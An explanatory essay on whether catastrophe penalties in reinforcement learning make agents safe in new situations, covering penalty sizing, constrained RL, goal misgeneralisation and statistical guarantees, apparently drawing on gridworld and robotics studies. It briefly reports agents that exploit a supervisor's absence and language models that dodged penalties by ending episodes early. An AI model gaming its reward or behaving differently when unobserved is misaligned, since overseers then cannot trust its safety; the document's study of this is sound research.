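# Whether catastrophe penalties in reinforcement learning produce safety that generalises

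## Catastrophe penalties, and what it means for safety to generalise

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. Designers can also use this signal to teach caution, by attaching a penalty during training to an event that must not happen, such as a robot striking a person. This is called a catastrophe penalty. The agent may learn to avoid the event in every situation it practised on, but that does not guarantee that it will avoid the event in other situations, or avoid similar harms that were never penalised.

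Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, studied the problem in about the smallest world that can pose it: a grid of five cells by five, with an agent, one goal cell and one lava cell. The *state* is the whole arrangement at a given moment, including where the agent stands. At each step the agent takes an *action*, here a move to a neighbouring cell, and receives a reward: +1 on reaching the goal, −1 on reaching the lava, 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run from the start to the end, which comes at the goal, at the lava, or after fifty steps without either. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. (Many algorithms discount it, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, with γ a little below 1.)

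The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. It is usually a neural network that takes an observation and outputs either an action or a probability for each action. The observation can contain less information than the state. In one version of the grid the agent sees everything, while in the other it starts with a view three cells wide and has to uncover the rest by moving. The *layout* is the arrangement of walls, goals and hazards, and the *dynamics* are the rules that determine which state follows from which action.

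Training adjusts the network to increase the average return. The only information it provides about lava is a penalty of −1 in episodes where the agent touches some.

### Three ways to discourage a catastrophe

The simplest catastrophe penalty is a fixed negative reward, as in the grid. Its size determines how much risk an agent will take to reach the goal. Suppose the only route to the goal carries a probability p of slipping into the lava. With rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava, taking the route earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and standing still earns 0, so an agent that maximises return takes the route whenever p is below one half. If the lava's reward is −9, the threshold falls to one in ten. In general, a penalty of size P makes the route worth taking when p is below 1/(1 + P).

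In a grid this simple, a designer can work out the right penalty in advance, but in most environments nobody can. Ray, Achiam and Amodei object in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that no calculation before training turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

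Another way is to end the episode at the catastrophe, so that the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, proved that this gives the same best policy as a hard limit on unsafe events, provided that the reward at termination is low enough. If it isn't, the agent may score better by ending the episode early. In the small test environments of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), for example, each step gives a reward of −1, the goal gives 50 and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. If lava only ended the episode, an agent that had not found the goal would score −3 by walking into the lava on its third step and −100 by wandering until time ran out. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) warns of the same problem for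 motors that shut down when a current or speed exceeds its limit. It suggests a terminal penalty of −1/(1 − γ), which equals the discounted total of a reward of −1 at every step forever.

Ending the episode also reduces the range of states the agent experiences, which Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. *CaT* (2024), a paper on legged robots, adds that an agent whose episode always stops at the first violation learns nothing about recovering from one. If a slippery floor later puts the robot in such a state, it has no training in how to respond. *CaT* instead makes termination a probability that rises with the size of the violation, and applies it only to the reward calculation, so the robot keeps moving.

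This has a drawback too, which *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) explains. The termination probability shrinks all reward terms by the same factor, including penalties, so a robot that violates a constraint badly enough is barely penalised for its other faults. The paper fixes this by writing every term as a non-negative reward, so that a violation can only lower the return.

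The remaining way keeps harm out of the reward altogether. A *cost function* marks unsafe events, and the designer sets a limit on the total:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, τ is a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one episode under that policy), and T is the last step. The reward at step t is r_t, and the cost c_t is 1 if something unsafe happens at that step and 0 if not. 𝔼 is the average over episodes, and d is the limit. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average total cost is at most d. This is constrained reinforcement learning, and Ray and colleagues argue that it should be the standard way to state safety requirements.

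A common way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts the cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. The designer sets d, the amount of harm to tolerate, and training raises λ while the cost exceeds d and lowers it otherwise.

If lava ends the episode, the total cost of an episode is 0 or 1, so setting the limit d to 0.1 permits one episode in ten to end in lava. Sun and colleagues separate tasks with a budget, where some cost is tolerable, from binary tasks, where d is zero, and they class lava as binary.

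Even a limit of zero constrains only an average over the episodes that the training environment generates. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026), which studies simulated diabetes patients, therefore calls the guarantees of such methods distribution-dependent. Ray and colleagues conjecture that cost functions will carry over well from task to task, since a rule against striking humans applies whatever the robot is building. That seems plausible for the cost function, but it does not follow that a policy trained with it will carry over too, because at deployment the network runs alone and is no longer trained on the cost.

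### A ladder of tests

"The agent is safe in new situations" can mean several things. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes each instance of an environment by a *context*, for example the random seed that generates a game level. The context stays fixed during an episode and can change between episodes. It may determine the starting state, the dynamics, what the agent observes, or the reward. An experiment on generalisation trains the agent on one set of contexts and tests it on another, with no further learning. For catastrophe penalties, it helps to distinguish five ways of choosing the training and test contexts.

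| Test | What differs from training | In the lava grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training layouts | Nothing | The grids the agent practised on |
| Same-distribution test | New layouts from the process that produced the training layouts | Lava and goal in a fresh random arrangement |
| Shifted test | Placement or dynamics come from a different process | Lava along an edge where it never lay before, or a floor on which the agent slides |
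| New hazard | A kind of danger that was absent from training | A pit, in a colour the network never received |
| Unpenalised harm | The harm is present and the penalty is not | Lava that burns as before, at a reward of 0 |

Kenton and colleagues run a same-distribution test. They draw separate sets of training and test grids from one distribution and assume that dangers, goals and dynamics stay the same. Safety Gym, the robot benchmark that Ray and colleagues built, redraws the layout at the start of every episode but sets no layouts aside for testing. Kwon and colleagues run a shifted test in which the dynamics change because the patients' bodies handle insulin differently, and the agent cannot observe the traits that cause the difference. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both kinds of test. For the same-distribution test, it holds out some target speeds for a running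 robot, and for the shifted test, it trains on obstacles and goals placed towards the centre.

Whether a test layout counts as a shifted test or a same-distribution one depends on the training set. In the lava world of Leike and colleagues, the agent trains on a single map, in which a bridge crosses a lake of lava, and is tested on a map with the bridge one cell higher or lower. Leike and colleagues deliberately rule out training on many variants, because the test map would then be one more sample from a familiar distribution and a much less demanding test. A claim that an agent "handled unseen layouts" therefore means little unless one knows how the training layouts were produced.

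The usual measure of what an agent loses on the way up is a gap. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as average return in training minus average return in testing. For safety the natural version uses cost, with the subtraction reversed:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_c(\pi,\ \text{test}) - J_c(\pi,\ \text{train})$$

where J_c is the expected total cost from the constrained problem. Kwon and colleagues use the name *safety generalisation gap* for the broader pattern, in which a policy meets its safety constraints in training and violates them on unseen patients. Kirk and colleagues caution that a gap of zero need not be good news, since a policy that acts at random probably has one. An agent that falls into the lava equally often everywhere also has a gap of zero. The test conditions may, besides, simply be easier than the training ones. So the gap is worth reporting next to the test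 result and cannot replace it.

### Robustness problems and specification problems

Leike and colleagues give each of their environments two scoring rules. The agent trains on a reward function R and never receives the *performance function* R\*, which scores what the designers want. When R and R\* are identical, the agent has the right objective but may still fail to achieve it under difficult conditions, which they call a *robustness problem*. When the two differ, they call it a *specification problem*, and an agent can do very well by R while doing badly by R\*. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses the same distinction for agents built on language models.

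Unlike the lava world, which is a robustness problem, an environment where the supervisor is sometimes absent is a specification problem. Stepping on a certain tile reduces the agent's reward by 30 only if the supervisor is present, while R\* subtracts 30 either way. Scoring the same policy by both rules shows how far the reward falls short of the intention. This works because the designers of a toy world can write R\* down. In practice, as Leike and colleagues note, R\* exists only implicitly in what the designer would have wanted.

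According to Leike and colleagues, robustness problems tend to correct themselves because a more robust agent earns more reward, whereas an agent has no incentive to fix a faulty reward. They therefore suggest giving specification problems higher priority. This argument applies only if the agent is still learning in the conditions where it fails. A policy frozen before deployment can't learn from its failures, and after a catastrophe that happens only once, there is no later episode where the agent could apply what it learned.

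Constraints do not change the division. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that a designer who can write a wrong reward can also write a wrong cost function, so constraints only move the problem. They reply that people can supply data for learning cost functions, just as they can for rewards. On the ladder, unpenalised harm is always a specification problem, but a new hazard can be either kind. If the cost function would have marked the pit as a hazard, the designers specified the task correctly and the agent lacked practice. If it marks only lava, the specification is incomplete, and more training on lava will not reveal the omission.

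### Why an agent ends up in the lava

If an agent that never touched lava in training walks into it on a new layout, it may have misperceived the hazard. The lava could be a new shade, or the network could detect the lava but misjudge the agent's position. Çağatan and Zhao describe an episode in which a model misjudged its position as level with the safe gap when it was still beneath a lava tile.

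The agent may instead have perceived the lava but been unable to avoid it. Kenton and colleagues also use CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. The fatal action in CoinRun comes several steps before the catastrophe, because the agent cannot turn back in mid-air, whereas the danger in the grid is always one move away.

Or the agent may have learned something other than avoiding lava. If the lava lay on the left in every training layout, "keep to the right" would earn the same reward in training as "keep off the lava". Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain that two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data but differ on the test data, and that which one training produces depends on the biases of the learning method and on chance. They call it goal misgeneralisation when the agent remains competent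 and its behaviour fits a goal other than the intended one. This can happen even with a correct reward, so a robustness problem in the sense of Leike and colleagues may still end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Failures of perception and control mostly fall under what Shah and colleagues call capability misgeneralisation, where the policy no longer does anything coherent.

The right fix for a failure to generalise depends on its cause. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improvements which normally help generalisation may be useless or harmful when an agent has learned the wrong goal, because the agent then pursues that goal more skilfully. For example, better vision will not help an agent that has learned to keep to the right instead of pursuing the intended goal.

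It is harder to tell the causes apart by observing an agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tries to do so by comparing how probable a path is for a goal-directed agent with how probable it is for a "device", which merely maps inputs to outputs. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) doubts that the distinction will often be clear in realistic settings, where a wrong goal may itself cause a loss of capability. A single catastrophe rate cannot identify the cause. That requires tests that change one thing at a time, such as the colour of the lava or which side it is on.

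### Counting catastrophes apart from timeouts

Kenton and colleagues treat running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching lava as a catastrophe, and they report separately the share of test layouts solved and the share that end in lava. Average return combines these outcomes, so agents with different catastrophe rates can have the same average return. Their rewards are +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for touching lava and 0 for timing out. Over 100 test grids, an agent that reaches the goal in 60, falls into the lava in 20 and times out in 20 has an average return of 0.4 and a catastrophe rate of 20 per cent. An agent that reaches the goal in 40 and times out in the other 60 has the same average return but a catastrophe rate of zero.

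The training signal can also blur the line between safety and task performance. In their version of CoinRun, the agent receives −5 for hitting an obstacle and the same −5 for running out of time, although the evaluation counts only the lava as a catastrophe. The hidden performance functions that Leike and colleagues wrote also combine safety with task success, so an agent that does nothing, and harms nothing, can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

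Ray and colleagues use a stricter ranking, in which any agent that breaks the constraint ranks below every agent that keeps it, whatever their returns. This rule suits catastrophes, but on its own it ranks inactive agents too highly. An agent that stands in a corner for fifty steps has a catastrophe rate of zero on every layout of the grid, so the share of layouts solved has to be reported alongside the catastrophe rate.

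## What theory says a penalty can teach

An agent that learned perfectly would finish training with the policy with the highest average return. Even that agent would sometimes risk the lava, because any finite penalty leaves some risks worth taking.

### A fixed penalty puts a price on lava

Take the rewards that Leike and colleagues use, 50 for the goal and −1 for each step, and add a penalty P for touching lava. One path reaches the goal in 6 steps, but at the third step the agent slips into lava with probability p. Another path takes 12 steps and carries no risk. The safe path is worth 50 − 12 = 38. The risky path is worth 50 − 6 = 44 if the agent gets through and −3 − P if it slips, which averages to

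$$(1-p)\cdot 44 + p\,(-3-P) = 44 - p\,(47+P)$$

The agent therefore prefers the safe path only if p(47 + P) exceeds 6. That happens when p is above about 6.2 per cent with P = 50, 1.1 per cent with P = 500, and 0.12 per cent with P = 5,000. No finite penalty lowers the threshold to zero. If p is 1 per cent and P is 500, the risky path is worth 38.5 against 38 for the safe one, so an agent that has learned correctly takes the risky path every time and burns about ten times in a thousand episodes.

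The 6 in that condition is the length of the detour, so the risk the agent accepts varies between layouts even when the penalty is fixed. If the safe path took 36 steps, an agent with P = 50 would accept a risk of up to 31 per cent. A designer who tuned P on short detours would therefore see more accidents on long ones, even if the agent had generalised perfectly. Where no safe path exists, a penalty of 50 is too small to stop the agent from entering the lava to end the episode early, since lava at the third step scores −53 and running out of time scores −100.

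A finite penalty can be enough when every action has a single certain outcome, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves. In its setting, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step forever. Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action leads to a violation within H\* steps. The best policy then never takes an unsafe action, provided that

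$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

The proof compares the most reward an agent could collect on its way to the violation with the least it could collect by staying safe. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H\* = 10, any C above about 0.11 is large enough. This agrees with the grid, where even a modest penalty rules out the path that is certain to burn if p can only be 0 or 1. But an agent that sees only three cells ahead has to act without knowing what lies beyond them, so it can still face a chance of burning even in a grid whose rules involve no chance.

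*ROSARL* (2023) has the agent estimate the penalty P instead of having the designer choose it. The agent tracks the smallest and largest rewards and values it has encountered, uses them to estimate what the paper calls a Minmax penalty, and receives that penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state. This penalty should be large enough for the rewards at hand, but it can't remove a risk that is present on every available route.

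### Letting training set the penalty

The Lagrangian method replaces P with the weight λ, which training adjusts. It combines the average return J_r, the average cost J_c and the limit d in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training changes the policy to push L up and changes λ to push it down. With λ held fixed, the policy's half of the work is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward r − λc, as Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, point out. One round goes like this:

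1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average cost.
2. Update the policy to raise the average total of r − λc.
3. Add η × (measured cost − d) to λ, where η is a step size. If the result is negative, set λ to 0.

In the grid with two paths, let touching lava have a cost of 1, and set p to 5 per cent, d to 1 per cent and η to 500. Suppose the agent finds the best policy for the current λ in every round. At λ = 0 it takes the risky path, whose cost of 0.05 exceeds the limit by 0.04, so λ rises by 20 a round. The safe path becomes better once 0.05 × (47 + λ) exceeds 6, that is, once λ exceeds 73. After four rounds λ is 80 and the agent switches to the safe path. Its cost is now zero, so λ falls by 5 a round, to 75 and then 70, where the risky path is better again. One risky round raises λ to 90, and four safe rounds bring it back to 70. This cycle repeats, so the agent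 takes the risky path in one round out of five, and its average cost is 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, which equals the limit.

So the method finds the right penalty, about 73, without anyone having to choose it. This answers Ray and colleagues' complaint that nobody can calculate the penalty in advance. But the rate averages 0.01 only over the whole cycle, and a designer deploys a single policy. If training stops in the wrong round, that policy always takes the risky path, at five times the permitted rate.

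Real policies change gradually, so the swings are less extreme, but they still occur. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) reports that standard Lagrangian methods oscillate, and that a technique from industrial control fixes much of this. The technique makes λ respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing, as well as to the accumulated excess.

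The limit also leaves some risk in place. An agent allowed a 1 per cent risk will take all of it whenever doing so increases its reward. Because the limit applies to an average, it also permits occasional episodes that are very unsafe. Ray and colleagues set the limit, d, at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which an agent can satisfy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode or with 1,000 in one episode out of forty. They mention stricter forms, such as a cap on the probability that the number of unsafe steps in an episode passes a threshold, or on the average number in the worst episodes. A very low limit on the average also makes unsafe episodes rare, because the chance of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Rabiei and colleagues therefore train with a limit of δ and conclude that an episode stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

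All of these quantities are still averages over the training conditions. Suppose that one training layout in ten contains lava, and the agent falls in on 10 per cent of those. Its average cost is 0.01, which meets the limit, so λ stops rising. If the same policy is then used where every layout contains lava, its catastrophe rate is 10 per cent, even though only the mix of layouts has changed.

### Two rules that earn the same return

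These calculations assume that the agent knows what to avoid. But the agent has to learn this in training, and with some sets of layouts it cannot.

In a simple example, an agent starts at the bottom of the middle column of a five-by-five grid, and the goal is at the top of that column. A wall cell in the centre forces the agent to pass on one side or the other. In every training layout, whatever else varies, red lava fills the two cells to the right of the wall. Passing on the left reaches the goal in 6 steps, for a return of 44. Passing on the right ends in lava at the third step, for a return of −3 − P, where P is the penalty. The penalty teaches the agent to turn left, and a larger penalty reinforces this more strongly.

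Two rules now fit everything that happened in training: "avoid red" and "avoid columns 4 and 5". Both send the agent left, and both earn 44. Under either rule the agent never touches lava, so it never incurs the penalty P, and raising P to a million changes neither return. The Lagrangian method doesn't distinguish the rules either, because both have a cost of zero. In general, if two policies produce the same trajectories in training, any reward, penalty or cost computed from those trajectories has the same average for both.

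The rules come apart only when the lava changes:

| Lava in the test | "Avoid red" | "Avoid columns 4 and 5" |
|---|---|---|
| Red, on the right (as in training) | Safe | Safe |
| Red, on the left | Safe | Burns |
| Black, on the right | May burn | Safe |
| Black, on the left | May burn | Burns |

The designers presumably wanted a different rule, "avoid whatever burns", which also earns 44 in training.

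Varying the layouts can break the tie. If a share q of the training layouts have the red lava on the left, "avoid red" still earns 44, while "avoid columns 4 and 5" earns 44 − q(47 + P), the same expression as for the risky path with q in place of p. At q = 0 the two rules earn the same return for every P. At q = 1 per cent the difference is about 1 point with P = 50 and about 5.5 points with P = 500. A larger penalty therefore widens the difference only if some layouts already distinguish the rules. Moving the lava doesn't distinguish "avoid red" from "avoid whatever burns" if the lava is always red.

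A rule about places can have advantages. Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that would solve their lava world with its shifted bridge. One senses the lava and reacts to it, while the other follows the path that stays furthest from where the lava lay in training, and so survives small shifts without sensing anything. The second policy also protects the agent from changes that happen between two sensor readings, but it would be useless in the mirrored grid above.

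When different rules earn the same return, which one the agent learns depends on its biases, as Shah and colleagues point out in their work on goal misgeneralisation. Some of these biases come from the network's design. Leike and colleagues' agents receive the grid as a table of numbers and feed it to a small network with separate weights for each cell. If lava never appeared in column 1 during training, training never shaped the network's response to lava there. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, applies the same small detector at every position, so what it learns about red in column 4 also applies in column 1. This makes "avoid red" the easier rule to learn, but it does not help the agent avoid black lava.

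Designers can also shape what a policy learns about hazards by choosing what it observes. In Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym, each simulated lidar sensor detects only one kind of object, so the policy receives hazards already sorted by kind. A policy that relied on such sensors would have little need to learn about columns or colours, but it would receive no input about a hazard that had no sensor of its own.

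### Lava drops out of the data

As an agent gets better at avoiding lava, it collects less evidence about lava. Rainbow, one of the agents that Leike and colleagues trained, learns from a store of its latest 10,000 steps. If its episodes last 12 steps, the store covers about 830 episodes. If one episode in a thousand includes a catastrophe, the store will often contain no record of the agent entering lava.

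Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that deep Q-networks, which learn to predict the return of each action, can forget a danger. A large negative reward discourages a catastrophe only while examples of it remain in the stored experience the network trains on. Keeping all past experience merely slows the forgetting, because the share of catastrophes in it shrinks towards zero. In a toy game called Adventure Seeker, a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill, and dies if it goes over the edge. The network quickly learned to stop short of the edge, but with further training it gradually came to always move uphill, and the player fell.

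Adding a second network fixed this, but replaying the catastrophes more often did not. The second network is trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states to predict whether a catastrophe is near, and the agent's training lowers the predicted return of an action in proportion to this "fear". Agents trained this way in Adventure Seeker stopped dying within 14 runs. The fear network preserves the memory of known dangers, but it learns from the same states as the agent, so it can't distinguish "red" from "columns 4 and 5" either.

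Forgetting is a more direct problem for algorithms that store no past experience, which Ray and colleagues say "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". The Lagrangian cycle in the grid is an example, because λ falls until the agent returns to the lava. Freezing the policy before deployment stops further forgetting, but some may already have occurred.

### What a clean test proves

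Suppose a frozen policy runs on N new layouts without a single catastrophe. If its true catastrophe rate is r, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − r)^N. The largest rate that still gives a clean run at least 5 per cent of the time is

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A thousand clean layouts therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million clean layouts.

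The calculation assumes that the layouts are independent draws from one process and that nobody used them to choose the policy. Someone who tests twenty policies and keeps one with no failures is more likely to have a policy that passed by luck, and must double the bound to about 6/N to be equally confident.

The bound applies only to the process that produced the layouts. The rule "avoid columns 4 and 5" would pass a test of a thousand layouts from the training process without a failure. Its failure rate on that process is below 0.3 per cent, but in the mirrored grid it is 100 per cent. A test on the right distribution can also miss rare layouts. If one layout in a thousand has its lava on the left, a test of a thousand layouts will contain none of them 37 per cent of the time. The 0.3 per cent bound would still be correct, since it covers the average, but it would not limit the failure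 rate on the rare layouts.

Leike and colleagues remark that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none. A run with no failures still puts an upper limit on how common the problem is among layouts of the kind tested.

### Guarantees without a separate test

A bound can also come from the training layouts themselves. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, adapt a theorem from supervised learning for this purpose. The designer starts with a probability distribution P₀ over policies, fixed before seeing any layout, and training turns it into another distribution, P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training layouts,

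$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \;\le\; C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here C_train is the average cost on the training layouts and C_new is the average cost on new ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution over policies. Fitting a policy closely to the training layouts increases this term and so weakens the guarantee. The theorem assumes that layouts are drawn independently from one distribution and that the cost lies between 0 and 1. To use the method, the designer must also be able to compute any policy's cost on each training layout, usually by simulation.

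Majumdar and colleagues tried this on a simulated ground robot that steers among 20 to 40 cylinders using a depth sensor. The cost is 1 if the robot hits something and 0 if not, so the average cost is the collision rate. They used a tighter version of the formula with δ = 0.01 and checked the results on 100,000 further layouts.

| Training layouts | Guaranteed collision rate | Measured collision rate |
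|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Using a hundred times as many layouts brought the guaranteed limit on the collision rate close to the actual rate, but barely changed the actual rate. The robot still collides in about one run in twelve, so a policy can have a sound guarantee and still be rather unsafe. These figures also come from a choice among only 50 simple steering rules. When the robot could adjust ten steering weights freely, 100 layouts guaranteed only that the collision rate would be at most 22.4 per cent, although the measured rate was 7.5 per cent.

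More recent work relaxes some of the conditions. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for data in which each step depends on the one before. The bound includes the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting point keeps affecting the process. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) samples whole trajectories from a trained policy and bounds the probability that the policy violates a safety constraint. The paper also warns that in complex environments an agent may rarely meet some states in training, and that visiting all of them may be infeasible.

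Guarantees can also cover changed conditions if the designer can put an upper limit on the change. Majumdar and colleagues extend their theorem to any test distribution whose KL divergence from the training distribution stays under a known cap. In their example, obstacles tend to be thin in training, while every width is equally likely in the test. With 5,000 training layouts and a cap of 0.0819, the theorem guaranteed a collision rate of at most 19.7 per cent, and the measured rate was 8.2 per cent. But the divergence is infinite if the test includes layouts that could never have appeared in training, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an agent trained with lava only on the right and tested with lava on the left.

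Rabiei and colleagues treat a change of dynamics. They train a policy for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, in a simplified simulator where the drone tilts instantly to whatever angle the policy commands. A real drone takes time, and a separate controller has to bring it to that angle. If the policy stays safe in the simulator with probability at least 1 − δ, the full system stays safe with probability at least

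$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,\big(e_0 + \beta D\big)$$

The initial error in the tilt is e₀, and α is the fraction of the error that survives each step. D is the total amount by which the commands change during the flight, β measures how much error those changes add, and L measures how strongly an error in tilt disturbs the drone's path. With illustrative values of δ = 0.05, L = 0.1, α = 0.5, e₀ = 0.1, β = 0.2 and D = 1, the guarantee falls from 95 to 89 per cent. A sluggish controller or a policy that commands sharp manoeuvres lowers it further, and can push it below zero, where it guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that once the drone reaches the commanded tilt, it moves exactly as the simulator predicts. It covers only one known kind of difference between simulator and reality, which does not include unexpected gusts of wind.

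All of these guarantees take the definition of safety as given. A harm that the definition leaves out can occur any number of times without affecting any of the bounds.

### Arguments that safety will carry over

Ray and colleagues are more hopeful about constraints. They expect cost functions to transfer between tasks. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it should not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and helps agents meet them more robustly. They argue that a learning method that exploits a problem's structure has fewer solutions to search through, and they support the conjecture further by contrasting a rule against striking humans with a reward for assembling one particular product.

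The example compares a narrow reward with a broad prohibition, and the prohibition seems to transfer better mainly because it is broad. A broad reward such as "finish what the customer ordered" would also transfer rather well, while a narrow prohibition such as "do not touch the vase on the left-hand shelf" would not. The conjecture is also harder to defend when the cost function is a trained network. If everyone in the training data wore overalls, the network may learn either "do not strike overalls" or "do not strike a human", because both fit the data equally well. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a learned cost function still works when the task changes.

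Ray and colleagues leave the problem of transferring the policy itself to future work. They describe an agent that moves to a new task with the same safety requirements but may forget how to meet them because its objective has changed. Designers who have the cost function could retrain the agent on the new task, but it might have to relearn the constraint by violating it.

The other hopeful argument comes from Leike and colleagues, who argue that in robustness problems the prospect of more reward gives the agent an incentive to improve. In the five-column grid, the agent gains q(47 + P) by replacing the rule "avoid columns 4 and 5" with "avoid red", where q is the share of training layouts with lava on the left. If no training layouts have lava there, it gains nothing by switching, however much the better rule would help it later.

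Their own results are consistent with this. After a million training steps on one lava world map, their two agents, Rainbow and A2C, averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5 on the shifted maps, where walking to the goal would have earned a positive return. Neither agent had ever been penalised in training for falling into the lava of the shifted maps.

When the failures do occur in training, the incentive works, but the agent may fail many times before it learns. In another of their environments, a robot must cross an island without entering the water, which destroys it. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than a hundred times. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real robot would have been destroyed the first time.

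The argument is stronger for an agent that plans ahead. If an agent could predict conditions it had never met, and expected to earn reward in them, it would have a reason to prepare for them during training. Rainbow and A2C do not do this. But an agent that plans ahead gains from reducing its penalty, so it has as much reason to look for an easy way to avoid the penalty as for a safe way to do the task. Some language models trained with penalties learned to avoid them by ending their episodes early.

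## Agents trained on one layout or a few

A demanding test of what an agent has learned from a penalty is to train it on one layout and then change that layout slightly. Leike and colleagues did this in 2017 with their lava world, moving the bridge up or down by one cell for the test.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were fairly new at the time. Rainbow is a deep Q-network with several refinements, while A2C adjusts its policy directly and learns only from its latest steps. They ran each algorithm with 20 random seeds. Because A2C's training sometimes collapsed, they dropped the worst quarter of the runs, which probably makes the published averages a little better than they would be with every run included.

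The poor average returns on the shifted maps, −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, came from erratic behaviour. In some episodes the agent ran straight at the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall until the 100 steps were up.

These averages don't show how often the agents touched lava. An agent scores −100 if it pushes against a wall for a whole episode and 40 if it reaches the goal in ten steps. If it scored −100 in four episodes out of five and 40 in the rest, it would average −72 without ever touching lava. If the penalty for touching lava is 50 points, an agent that never reached the goal could average almost the same by falling in at the third step in 59 per cent of episodes and timing out in the others. Leike and colleagues saw both kinds of failure, so the catastrophe rate was above zero, but it could have been low or high.

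Memorisation alone doesn't explain why the agent pushed against a wall for a hundred steps, because an agent that had only memorised its route would walk it again. A likely cause is the way the network processes the map. Each cell enters the network as a number x, which the network multiplies by a weight w before adding a constant b. During training, a cell of the lava lake almost always holds the same number, so training can correct the sum wx + b, but the data don't determine how to divide it between w and b. When the bridge moves, x changes, and the sum changes by an amount that depends partly on the random weights the network started with. The agent's choices can then shift in ways unrelated to danger.

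Varying the bridge's position during training would probably have fixed this fault, but Leike and colleagues ruled that out because they wanted algorithms that cope with changes not seen in training. They suggested looking for such algorithms in control theory, risk-sensitive methods and networks that estimate their own uncertainty. The rule makes sense for that purpose, but it makes the test harsher than ordinary engineering, where a designer who knew that bridges move would move them in training.

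### A hazard signal that the agents ignored

In the island navigation environment, water destroys the robot. The map never changes, and the challenge is to learn without accidents. At every step, the agent receives its distance in moves from the nearest water. Leike and colleagues wanted this distance to stay above zero even while the agent was learning.

The signal contains enough information to prevent most accidents. One move changes the distance to water by at most one, so every move is safe when the distance is two or more. When the distance is one, the agent also needs to know which neighbouring cell is water.

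Neither algorithm had a way to treat the distance as a limit, so both ignored it and entered the water more than 100 times. This means that adding a danger reading to a standard algorithm's inputs isn't enough to make it cautious. The result isn't evidence about new layouts, because the agents trained and ran on the same island.

These are results for small networks from 2017, and Çağatan and Zhao have since run language models through the same gridworlds.

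### From one layout to a thousand

Two years later, Kenton and colleagues studied the question with their five-by-five lava grids, varying the number of training layouts up to 1,000. They trained the basic agent, a three-layer deep Q-network, for a million episodes and then ran it on unseen grids. They used nine random seeds for each method.

After training on 1,000 grids, the network played those grids almost perfectly but still walked into lava on some unseen ones. Kenton and colleagues stress that it did not always "fail gracefully", meaning run out of time. When it missed the goal, it often ended in the lava.

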